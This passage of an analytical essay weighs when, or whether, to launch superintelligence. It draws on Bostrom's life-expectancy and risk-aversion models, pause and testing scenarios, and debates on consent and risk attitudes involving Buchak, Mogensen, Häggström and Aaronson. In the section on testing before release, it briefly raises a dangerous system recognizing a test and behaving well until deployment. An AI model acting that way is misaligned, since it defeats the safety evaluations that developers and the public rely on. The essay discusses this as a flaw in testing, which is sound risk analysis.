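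### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks rapid AI development is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which its opponents sometimes compare it. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but will probably die within months without it. Similarly, giving up superintelligence would not make anyone safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

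The two comparisons use different baselines. Someone playing Russian roulette and a surgical patient might both have a one-in-six chance of dying today. But the player risks a normal lifespan for nothing, so the expected loss is large. The patient risks only a few months of life for the chance of many years, which makes the surgery a large expected gain.

The right baseline depends on whose future is at stake. Everyone now alive will die, but humanity can continue as new people are born. A failed operation kills only the patient, but a failed launch would kill everyone else too and prevent all later generations, as a reader objected in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The surgery comparison therefore suits a person thinking only about their own lifespan better than it suits a government.

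### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

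(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

At a 90% risk, for example, life expectancy would be 140 years, three and a half times its present level, even though everyone would probably die at once. This is an extreme version of gamble B, because its high average comes entirely from an unlikely success.

The calculation behind the 97% shows only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk. It leaves out much else that matters, including diminishing returns to extra years. When a reader of the forum version mistook the figure for a recommendation, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

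The figure also depends on very long lives and on giving distant years full weight. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the cutoff would be 33%. If people discounted future years at 3% a year, the 1,400 years would be worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18, so the cutoff would be 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the cutoff would rise to 72%.

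### Caution about years of life

A person may also value each extra year less the more years they already expect to have. Bostrom models this with constant relative risk aversion over the total quality-adjusted life-years a person has left. He sets the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, at 0.26, near the middle of the 0.15 to 0.35 range he takes from health economists' research on how people value length of life.

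The effect is easiest to see with fixed lifespans. Suppose that declining the launch gives a person exactly 40 more years, a successful launch gives them 1,400, and a failed one gives them none. If γ is below 1, having no years left has a utility of zero, so the launch is worth accepting when

(1 − x) × 1,400^(1−γ) > 40^(1−γ).

Because 1,400 is 35 times 40, the risk cutoff is

1 − 35^(−(1−γ)).

The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column applies the same utility function to a 30-year-old's whole life, including the years already lived, so the three possible lifetimes are 30, 70 and 1,430 years.

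| γ | Cutoff counting only years left | Cutoff counting the whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | none | 78% |
| 2 | none | 42% |

In the middle column, the cutoff falls to zero as γ approaches 1, as it does for any gamble that could leave the chooser with nothing. In the last column, dying now still counts as having lived 30 years, which has a finite utility. The gamble is the same in both columns, so the cutoffs differ only because the chooser scores death differently.

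For this reason, Bostrom's values of γ can't be compared directly with those for consumption. Jones's γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year, and he then adds up the value of the years. His planner with γ = 2 therefore values twice as many equally good years twice as much, while Bostrom's chooser with γ = 0.26 values them only 1.67 times as much. Jones also sets the value of death a fixed amount below that of present life, so the loss is finite whatever γ is. Bostrom sets death at the zero point of the quantity to which γ applies, so a γ of 1 or more rules out any risk.

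A γ of 0.26 may be too low. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept those stakes if the chance of survival were above 60%. Someone who insisted on a 90% chance would have a γ of about 0.85, and the highest risk of death they would accept for the 1,400 years would be 42%, not 93%. Nobody has ever chosen between lives of 40 and 1,400 years, so applying estimates from ordinary lifespans to such a choice is a large extrapolation.

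Some people think that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. On this view, a 30-year-old with 40 years left would gain nothing from a longer life, so if AI made life both longer and twice as good, their cutoff would be 50%. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life can still be precious after 80, but it is little help in judging whether the thousandth year would be worth as much as the eightieth.

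### Now or later

Besides launching AI now or never, people might wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose that the risk is 50% now and falls each year by a tenth of its remaining level. Launching now would give a life expectancy of 700 years, compared with 40 if AI were never launched. Waiting 9.4 years would give about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime.

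Bostrom remarks that once life after the launch is attractive enough, the main concern becomes maximizing the chance of reaching it. A person reaches it by surviving the wait and then surviving the launch. If b is the yearly rate of death during the wait and p is the risk of the launch, which falls at a rate r, a short extra delay lowers the chance of reaching the prize by b × (1 − p) a year and raises it by r × p. The best time to launch is when these are equal, which is when

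p = b / (b + r).

With b at 2.5% and the risk falling by 10% a year (r = 0.105), this gives a cutoff of 19%. No prize, however large, justifies launching at a higher risk if the launch can wait. But in the yes-or-no choice, a large enough prize would raise the cutoff towards 100%.

Choosing a launch date by its probability of success works well here, because the prize and the loss are nearly the same for every date. The rule would be a poor guide to whether to launch at all. Never launching has no chance of reaching the prize, so following the rule would mean launching even if the launch were 99.9% likely to kill everyone.

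The level of risk at which to stop waiting depends heavily on how dangerous the wait is. The figures below use the same formula and again assume that the launch risk falls by 10% a year.

| What can go wrong during the wait | Yearly rate | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|---|
| Death of someone with 5 years left | 20% | 65% |
| Death of someone with 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% |
| Death of someone with 60 years left | 1.7% | 14% |
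| Death of someone with 100 years left | 1% | 9% |
| Human extinction from other causes, at an assumed rate | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Old and sick people therefore have a selfish reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy people do. Bostrom adds that a society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off, because those people have less to lose and less time to wait.

One forum reader worried that people who repeated the calculation every year would always decide to wait longer. In this model they would not, because the risk eventually falls low enough that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

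Bostrom's other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the distant years that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay drops to 6.7 years. Adding risk aversion with γ = 0.26 raises it to 8.4 years. The table gives the best delays under all three assumptions.

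| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

When the initial risk is high, it is worth waiting longer if safety progress is slow than if it is fast, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk. At lower initial risks, waiting may be hardly worthwhile if progress is slow.

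The four-day delay arises because, with death now scored as zero, the utility function gives the first few days of remaining life an extremely high value. Safety has almost nothing to do with it, since four days of research would lower the 20% risk by only about 0.002 percentage points. That high value is a reason to doubt the utility function for very short lives.

The delays also leave a lot of risk. If the initial risk is 50% or more and safety work lowers it by 10% a year, this mildly risk-averse planner launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If safety work halves the risk every year, that chance is about 4% at launch. The final risk therefore depends much more on the pace of safety research than on the initial danger.

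### A pause before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easier problems.

In one scenario, a system is ready now. Safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. With the same discounting, quality of life and γ as in the table above, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends when safety progress slows. At an initial risk of 50%, the pause of 1.3 years still leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe.

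Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose the risk starts at 50%, development would normally take ten years, and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year during that time. The best plan in his model would then be to finish development at once, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years. Keeping to the normal schedule and then pausing would leave a final risk of about 16%, compared with 26% under the fast plan, but it would delay the launch by ten years, during which about a fifth of the people now alive would die.

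This advice depends on the pause happening. A government or company that rushed development and then skipped the pause would lose both the early safety work and the most productive period of research. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this would need no new regulator and would end when a rival caught up. But he estimates that present leads are only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables.

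Longer pauses would need governments or international agreements, and Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could backfire. They might push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into permanent bans. Computing power might also accumulate during a pause and make progress dangerously sudden afterwards. A forum reader replied that many of these examples show pauses failing, not a working pause causing harm. That is true, but the chance of failure still matters when deciding whether to attempt a pause.

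### Testing before release

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system whose risk is 30% at that point has a 30% chance of failing the test.

By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40%. If the system passes, the developers' estimate drops to about 24%, because safe systems pass more often. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%. The best policy is therefore a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. In the scenario above, the average delay would be 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1% and 8.9 years if it was really 99%.

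Testing can make the launch later and safer, or earlier and riskier. In that scenario, it lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, where safety progress stays faster for longer, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves expected utility by about 3% to 4% in both scenarios because it lets developers launch the safer systems early and hold back the more dangerous ones.

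These gains are small partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and insensitive tests, which can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He also points out that tests are useful only if decision makers are willing to act on the results. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that dangerous systems fail tests in proportion to their danger. If a dangerous system could recognize a test and behave well until its release, it would pass, and passing would be much weaker evidence of safety.

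Developers can learn more by releasing a technology gradually, if the damage from a limited release stays limited. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous. Sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back after a disaster. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

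Waiting can then be better than adopting immediately, even when immediate adoption has a positive expected value, as with medical treatments that are hard to withdraw. For example, ten industries could each gain 1 a year for ten years from a new technology, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case each industry that adopts it loses 50 and can't undo the loss. If all ten adopt it immediately, each can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, for a total of 40. If one goes first and a year of use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the other nine can wait and adopt it only if it is harmless, and each can expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The total, including the first industry's 4, is then 76.9.

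The example assumes that the harm can be contained within the first industry. If one release could kill everyone, a trial in a single industry would not limit the harm, and developers would have to learn as much as possible before any release.

### When speed lowers the risk

Waiting also prolongs exposure to existing dangers, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that faster progress can lower the total risk. Suppose that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss) depends only on how advanced technology is. If society spends 100 years at levels of technology with a 0.2% yearly risk before reaching safety, the total risk is about 18%. If it passes through the same levels twice as fast, the total risk is about 9.5%.

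Stopping at a dangerous level of technology would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe if it never falls. But faster progress helps only if technology eventually becomes safe, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk can rise at first and then fall as richer societies spend more on protection.

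This argument applies to progress as a whole, so it does not justify speeding up AI alone. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, new technology adds dangers while safeguards improve independently. Speeding up the technology without the safeguards can then make an avoidable catastrophe certain. They also consider risks that come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each step of development carries a fixed risk, taking the steps sooner does not change the total risk, but never taking them avoids it.

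The launch in Bostrom's model is a step of this kind, but its risk falls while people wait. Launching sooner therefore makes the launch itself more dangerous and reduces only the other dangers people face while waiting, such as war and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is thus a good reason not to assume that standing still is safe, but a weaker reason to shorten safety work on a particular system.

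### Future people and other values

The most common criticism of Bostrom's analysis is that it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the far future a central concern of longtermism. A forum reader added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might already be extinct if they had.

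The last row of the earlier table shows how much this omission matters. A planner who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would not count ordinary deaths against waiting. If other causes of extinction had a combined risk of 0.1% a year, that planner would wait until the launch risk fell to about 0.9%, whereas a person with 40 years left would wait only until it fell to 19%. The planner would wait nearly 38 years if the launch risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year.

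Even a modest concern for future people makes the best delay before launch much longer. One forum reader rebuilt Bostrom's simplest timing model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from almost 19% to about 6%.

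Bostrom replied that he does not think only the interests of people now alive matter, and that a view based on those interests may be one part of a more plausible one. His earlier papers examined the impersonal view, which also counts future people. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but Häggström objects that it lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions that policymakers may take literally. Bostrom's paper makes a literal reading more likely by stating without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

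Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, because they also want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to make sense. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. That wish could change the result considerably, because people who had it would lose more from a failed launch than their own remaining years.

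Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess fits Bostrom's own observation that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip. Häggström also criticizes the paper for not discussing consent, which the next section covers.

Other forum readers objected that death may not be the worst outcome, because a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the 97% cutoff would fall to 49%, even for a risk-neutral person. As in Pettigrew's extinction example, a small chance of an outcome worse than death can matter more than a much larger chance of death.

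### Safer ways to live longer

Several readers also questioned whether superintelligence and death by about 80 are the only alternatives. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and some people hope that cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains at very low temperatures, will allow later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He thinks less advanced AI might speed up medical research, which would be another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

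One reader complained that Bostrom calculates what would happen if mortality fell but never estimates how likely that is. Such an estimate would matter much more for deciding when to launch than for deciding whether to launch at all. If medicine raised average remaining life from 40 to 100 years, the risk cutoff for launching at all would drop only from 97% to 93%. But the risk at which to stop waiting would fall from 19% to 9%, and the best delay, if the risk started at 50%, would grow from about 9 years to 17.

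## Taking risks on behalf of everyone

In Bostrom's models, a person with five years left to live would accept a much higher risk to launch superintelligence than a person with 60 years left, but there can be only one launch. Whoever makes the decision risks the lives of people who may be more or less cautious than the decider. People can agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome is, and still disagree about how much extra weight the bad outcomes deserve. In risk-weighted expected utility, the function r sets that weight, so the decider needs to know whose r to use.

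One of Jones's gambles shows how much this matters. For people with logarithmic utility, extinction scored 0, life at present consumption 6, and life at 55 times present consumption 10. If the chance of survival is p, the gamble scores r(p) × 10, so it is worth taking if r(p) is at least 0.6.

| Whose attitude counts | r(p) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The decider's own, if the decider is bold | √p | 64% |
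| Nobody's (risk neutrality) | p | 40% |
| The average of those affected, if half are risk-neutral and half very cautious | average of p and p^2.6 | 26% |
| The most cautious attitude that is still reasonable | p^2.6 | 18% |

The argument for using the decider's own attitude to risk is that many attitudes are reasonable and nothing singles one out as correct. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, compares using the decider's own attitude to paternalism, because the decider acts for other people's good but overrides their view of which risks are worth taking. A decider who admits that those people's attitudes are just as reasonable has even less excuse for ignoring them than an ordinary paternalist, who claims to know better.

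### Spreading a risk over many people

The best-known argument for risk neutrality in public decisions comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their 1970 conclusion that, when the public bears the risks, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments". They reasoned that a government can divide the risk of a project among very many people.

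Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $3 billion or losing $1 billion, and everyone who shares the result has $100,000 and logarithmic utility of wealth.

| Number of people sharing | Each person's gain or loss | Cost of the risk to each | Total cost of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | +$3,000 or −$1,000 | about $20 | about $20 million |
| 100 million | +$30 or −$10 | about a fifth of a cent | about $200,000 |

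The cost of the risk to each person falls with the square of their share, so the total cost shrinks as more people share the risk. The expected total gain stays at $1 billion, and with enough people it is the only thing that matters.

Foldes and Rees argue in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) that the theorem applies in very few real cases. It requires each person's share of the risk to become negligible as the population grows, which does not happen with public goods, because one person's benefit leaves no less for others. The risk of extinction is a public harm of the same kind. A 1% chance that everyone dies is a 1% chance of death for each person, whether there are a million people or eight billion, so a larger population only increases the number who would die.

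The theorem also requires the project's results to be independent of people's other income. Baumstark and Gollier likewise limit it to benefits that don't vary with the whole economy. AI would probably fail this test too, since its largest gains would come in futures where people were already rich, when extra money is worth least. Foldes and Rees add that some gains and losses fall on small groups, and that the government would have to tax all the gains and compensate all the losses to spread them evenly.

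Arrow and Lind's argument may justify ignoring the risk that a government testing laboratory goes over budget, but it can't justify ignoring risk when everyone could die at once. Someone could still favour risk neutrality about lives because every life matters equally, but risk neutrality also imposes one attitude to risk on people who may not share it.

### Buchak's default

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume by default that they have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If we know their real attitude, we should use that instead. The aim is to take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject as too great.

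Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but does not need permission to arrive late because of the repair. This is true even if all the passengers would have preferred to travel without seat belts.

Buchak speculates that it is reasonable to give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. The function r(p) = p^2.6 in the first table has roughly this effect. Maximin goes too far because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well. Buchak compares this weighting with a 1993 study by Nord, in which people making a hypothetical choice about medical treatment gave roughly the same extra weight to the worse-off half of patients. That study is about sharing benefits fairly, so it is only weak evidence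 about attitudes to catastrophe.

Buchak applies the default to climate policy with invented numbers. Without limits on emissions, there is a 5% chance of drastic warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for future people and −1,000 for present people. Otherwise everyone gets 500. Limits cut the chance of drastic warming to 1%, but everyone gets 0 instead of 500 if it doesn't happen.

| | Future people, risk-neutral | Future people, r(p) = p^2.5 | Present people, risk-neutral |
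|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −25 | −764 | +425 |
| Limits | −100 | −248 | −10 |

Risk-neutral future people would prefer no limits, but very cautious ones would prefer limits by 516 units. Present people prefer no limits by 435 units. Buchak assumes that there are at least as many future people as present ones, so the cautious future people's preference for limits outweighs that of present people for no limits.

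An alternative is to assume that strangers have an average attitude to risk. Buchak replies that averages matter only if they are good evidence of what the person affected would accept. If a slight majority of people prefer chocolate, that is reason enough to buy a friend chocolate ice cream, because there is no default flavour, but Buchak thinks that a slight majority in favour of a risk is not reason enough to impose it on a stranger.

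The weakest part of the theory is its asymmetry. It allows people who suffer from a risk to complain that the decision-maker was too bold, but does not allow people who miss a large gain to complain that the decision-maker was too cautious. Buchak admits not knowing why the two should differ and relies on how people ordinarily judge such cases. The asymmetry is plausible for seat belts, where caution takes a few minutes, but less plausible when a delay means that sick people die before a cure arrives.

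Buchak has also used the default to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. That argument depends on what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) considers the assumption of equal chances untenable.

### A 10% chance that everyone dies

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of the population. In a population of eight billion, the two outcomes compare as follows.

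| | 10% chance that everyone dies | Certain death of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | 90% | 0% |
| Chance that humanity ends | 10% | 0% |
| Survivors, scored with r(p) = p² | 6.48 billion | 7.2 billion |

Many people do not think these are equally bad. Some would choose the first, as would anyone who went by the chance of avoiding harm, because it will probably harm nobody and, if it does, everyone shares the same fate. Others would choose the second because it leaves survivors who can rebuild and have children. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive means 8,000 deaths on average. The average loss rises to 10 billion lives if it includes the 10^16 future people whom Bostrom estimated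 the Earth could support. Häggström doesn't rely on either figure, because he doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a sound method.

The last row of the table gives another reason to prefer the second option, but that reason depends on the order of the calculation. A decider who is cautious about the total adds up the survivors in each outcome and then applies r. A decider who respects each person's attitude applies r to that person's own chance of survival and then adds up the results. With ordinary expected utility, the order makes no difference. Here, the first decider prefers the certain death of 10%, and the second decider is indifferent because each person has a 90% chance of survival in both options.

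The first method can even go against everyone's wishes. With r(p) = p², a decider who is cautious about the total would choose the certain death of 15% of the population (a score of 6.8 billion) over a 10% chance that everyone dies. But anyone who cares only about their own survival would prefer a 10% chance of dying to a 15% chance.

Pettigrew recommends the first method, with an r that averages the attitudes of the people affected, giving more weight to the more cautious. In the opening table, giving the cautious half of the population three quarters of the weight would lower the acceptable risk from 26% to 21%. Mogensen objects with an example based on the Allais lotteries. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have r(p) = p² and get the same benefit from money.

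| Number drawn | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million |
| 2–11 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million |
| 12–100 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Both people prefer the first option, which gives Afryea a sure million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of 5 million. But whatever the number, the total benefit is the same in both options, so someone who looked only at totals would be indifferent.

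Pettigrew replied that the decider only has to justify the choice of r to the people affected, because morality settles how good the outcomes are. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because the two options would tie under any r, and the decider would still have no answer to two people who both wanted the first. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* (2021) similarly objects that Buchak's theory of distribution can recommend choices that every rational person affected would reject.

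Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes requires the second method, in which the decider evaluates each person's prospects first. The drawback is that the decider can no longer care only about how good the outcomes are.

### People who may never exist

The second method has a problem of its own when a choice affects who will exist. Calculating a person's expected welfare requires a level of welfare for that person in every possible outcome. Someone who will be born only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the outcomes where humanity goes extinct.

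One could set the welfare of people who never exist at zero. Mogensen finds this not credible, because people who don't exist have no amount of anything, including height and weight. One could also take each possible population separately, work out its members' prospects if it exists, and then apply r to the results. Mogensen tests this with three equally likely outcomes and r(p) = p².

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
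|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never born | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never born, or 1 |

If Csaba is never born in outcome 3, each outcome has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble scores 6.67. If Csaba is born in outcome 3 and has a life worth 1, outcomes 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method combines them. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 after weighting by r, and Csaba's prospects are worth 0.25. That population therefore scores 5.25 instead of 10, and the gamble scores 4.56. Adding a life worth living lowers the gamble's score by almost a third.

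Mogensen knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and still gives acceptable results when it is not. A decider could consider only the attitudes of people who are certain to exist and treat possible people's interests separately. Mogensen thinks this is reasonable, but it would make other people's attitudes almost irrelevant to choices about the distant future. It would also undermine Buchak's climate argument if the choice of policy affects who is born. The objection is weaker for the eight billion people now alive, because they exist whether or not a company releases an AI system. A decider can still take account of their attitudes to risk, and can ask them what those attitudes are.

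### Asking permission

Häggström's paper opens with a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when he was writing in August 2025. The two cases differ in three main ways: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from the AI system, far more is at stake with it, and the driver at least asks permission. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

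The size of the stakes is the least convincing of these objections, because the possible benefits of AI are also much larger. A 1% chance of death takes about five months of life, on average, from a passenger with 40 years left, which is far too much to lose for saving five minutes. But someone who would gain several extra years from AI could come out ahead on average by taking the same risk. The lack of permission is a better objection, because a driver who jumped the bridge without asking would wrong the passengers even if the risk were worth taking.

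Doctors get each patient's informed consent, but Häggström does not think this model works for technologies that affect whole societies. He follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that giving every person a veto would stop almost all large projects, while withholding it would expose some people to risks they never agreed to, which is not informed consent. If just one person in a million objected, a worldwide project would face 8,000 vetoes. Vetoes could also block safety measures, since a sick person hoping for a cure might reject a pause in AI development.

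Häggström therefore calls for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He says neither condition is met now. He adds that companies would need such consent even if there were no danger of extinction, because successful AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working at OpenAI, questions this kind of demand in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power, cars or the internet, and what right anyone has to take language models away now that people have them. This is a fair reply to the argument about disruption, because those inventions also transformed society without a vote, but it is weaker against the argument about extinction, because nobody expected the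 printing press to cause human extinction.

Elections would not fully solve the problem of consent either. Voters in one country can't consent for people in another, and a majority can impose a risk on a more cautious minority. Suppose five people would accept extinction risks of at most 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50% for the same benefits. If each has a veto, the group can accept no risk. Under majority rule, it can accept up to 2%. The average of the five figures is nearly 12%, but four of the five would vote against a risk that high.

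### The Faust parameter

Aaronson calls such a personal limit a "Faust parameter", after the scholar in the legend who sells his soul for knowledge. He defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to whichever of humanity's greatest questions have them. He says his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. A person's limits under the two definitions could be quite different, because they might care little about the origin of the universe but a great deal about curing cancer.

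In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was only the risk he would tolerate, though some readers had taken it as a forecast. He then gave a separate forecast, also about 2%, for the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution. If AI prevents as much extinction risk as it causes, the total risk doesn't rise, so even somebody with a Faust parameter of zero could accept it.

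For someone who maximizes expected utility, the Faust parameter is one minus the break-even chance of success. A Faust parameter of 2% therefore means the loss if everyone dies is 49 times as large as the gain if AI goes well.

People's limits differ partly because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Suppose a successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, and people value each year equally. The last column uses the very cautious r(p) = p^2.6 from the opening table.

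| Person | Limit if risk-neutral | Limit if very cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill, 2 years left | 91% | 60% |
| Old, 10 years left | 67% | 34% |
| Middle-aged, 40 years left | 33% | 14% |
| Young, 60 years left | 25% | 10% |
| Middle-aged, and thinks the end of humanity would be ten times as bad as their own death | 4.8% | 1.9% |

As in Bostrom's models, people with fewer years left accept more risk. Concern for later generations can matter even more than age or health, although it would have less effect on someone who expected AI to make those generations much better off. The very cautious attitude lowers the highest acceptable risk in every case, but that risk is still several times higher for the seriously ill person than for the young one. People would therefore still disagree about AI even if they agreed on how cautious to be.

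The risk a person would accept also depends on their wealth. If AI multiplied everyone's consumption by ten without lengthening their lives, then under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, a person with average consumption would accept a risk of up to 13%. The limit would be 26% for someone who consumes half as much and 6% for someone who consumes twice as much.

Häggström does not give his own limit, but he says it is far above 10^−30, since crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. He also says it is far below the present risk from AI, which he puts at 10% or more. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He warns against applying a limit of 2% to each new model separately, because the risks add up.

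Häggström also cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence. But support for a slowdown does not show how much risk people would accept. One voter may be willing to accept a 5% risk but want a slowdown because they think the risk is 20%. Another may think the risk is 1% but refuse to accept more than 0.1%. Better evidence of safety could persuade the first voter long before the second. To measure the public's tolerance, a survey would have to describe the benefits, state the risk as a given and vary it until people changed their answers.

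## Deciding whether to release an AI model

A company about to release an AI model rarely knows how much risk the public would accept. It usually just believes that the model will help many more people than it hurts. That belief may not be enough to justify releasing the model, even if it suggests that the model will probably do more good than harm.

### The missing premise

The argument needs more premises than the one it states. A full version would be:

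1. The system will probably do more good than harm.
2. The possible harm is not so large that it outweighs the better odds of doing good.
3. An option that does more good than harm on average is worth taking.
4. No other option, such as releasing the system later or with stronger safeguards, would be better.

The first premise is only about the chance of benefit, and gamble A in the first section met it with a 90% chance of a gain and a negative average. The second premise is about sizes. Let B be the average benefit if the system does good, H the average harm if it does harm, and q the chance of harm. On average, releasing the system gains (1 − q) × B − q × H, which is positive when

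q < B / (B + H).

This is the earlier break-even formula, written for the chance of harm instead of the chance of success. If the possible benefit B and harm H are equally large, the limit is 50%, and "probably beneficial" is a good enough reason for a risk-neutral developer to release the system. If H is 2,000 times B, the limit is 1 in 2,001, or just under 0.05%. A system with a 99.9% chance of doing good has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, which is about twice that limit, and releasing it would lose about B on average.

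Risk aversion lowers the limit on the acceptable chance of harm. The table shows this limit for a risk-neutral developer and for two developers who use risk-weighted expected utility, with the functions r from the previous sections.

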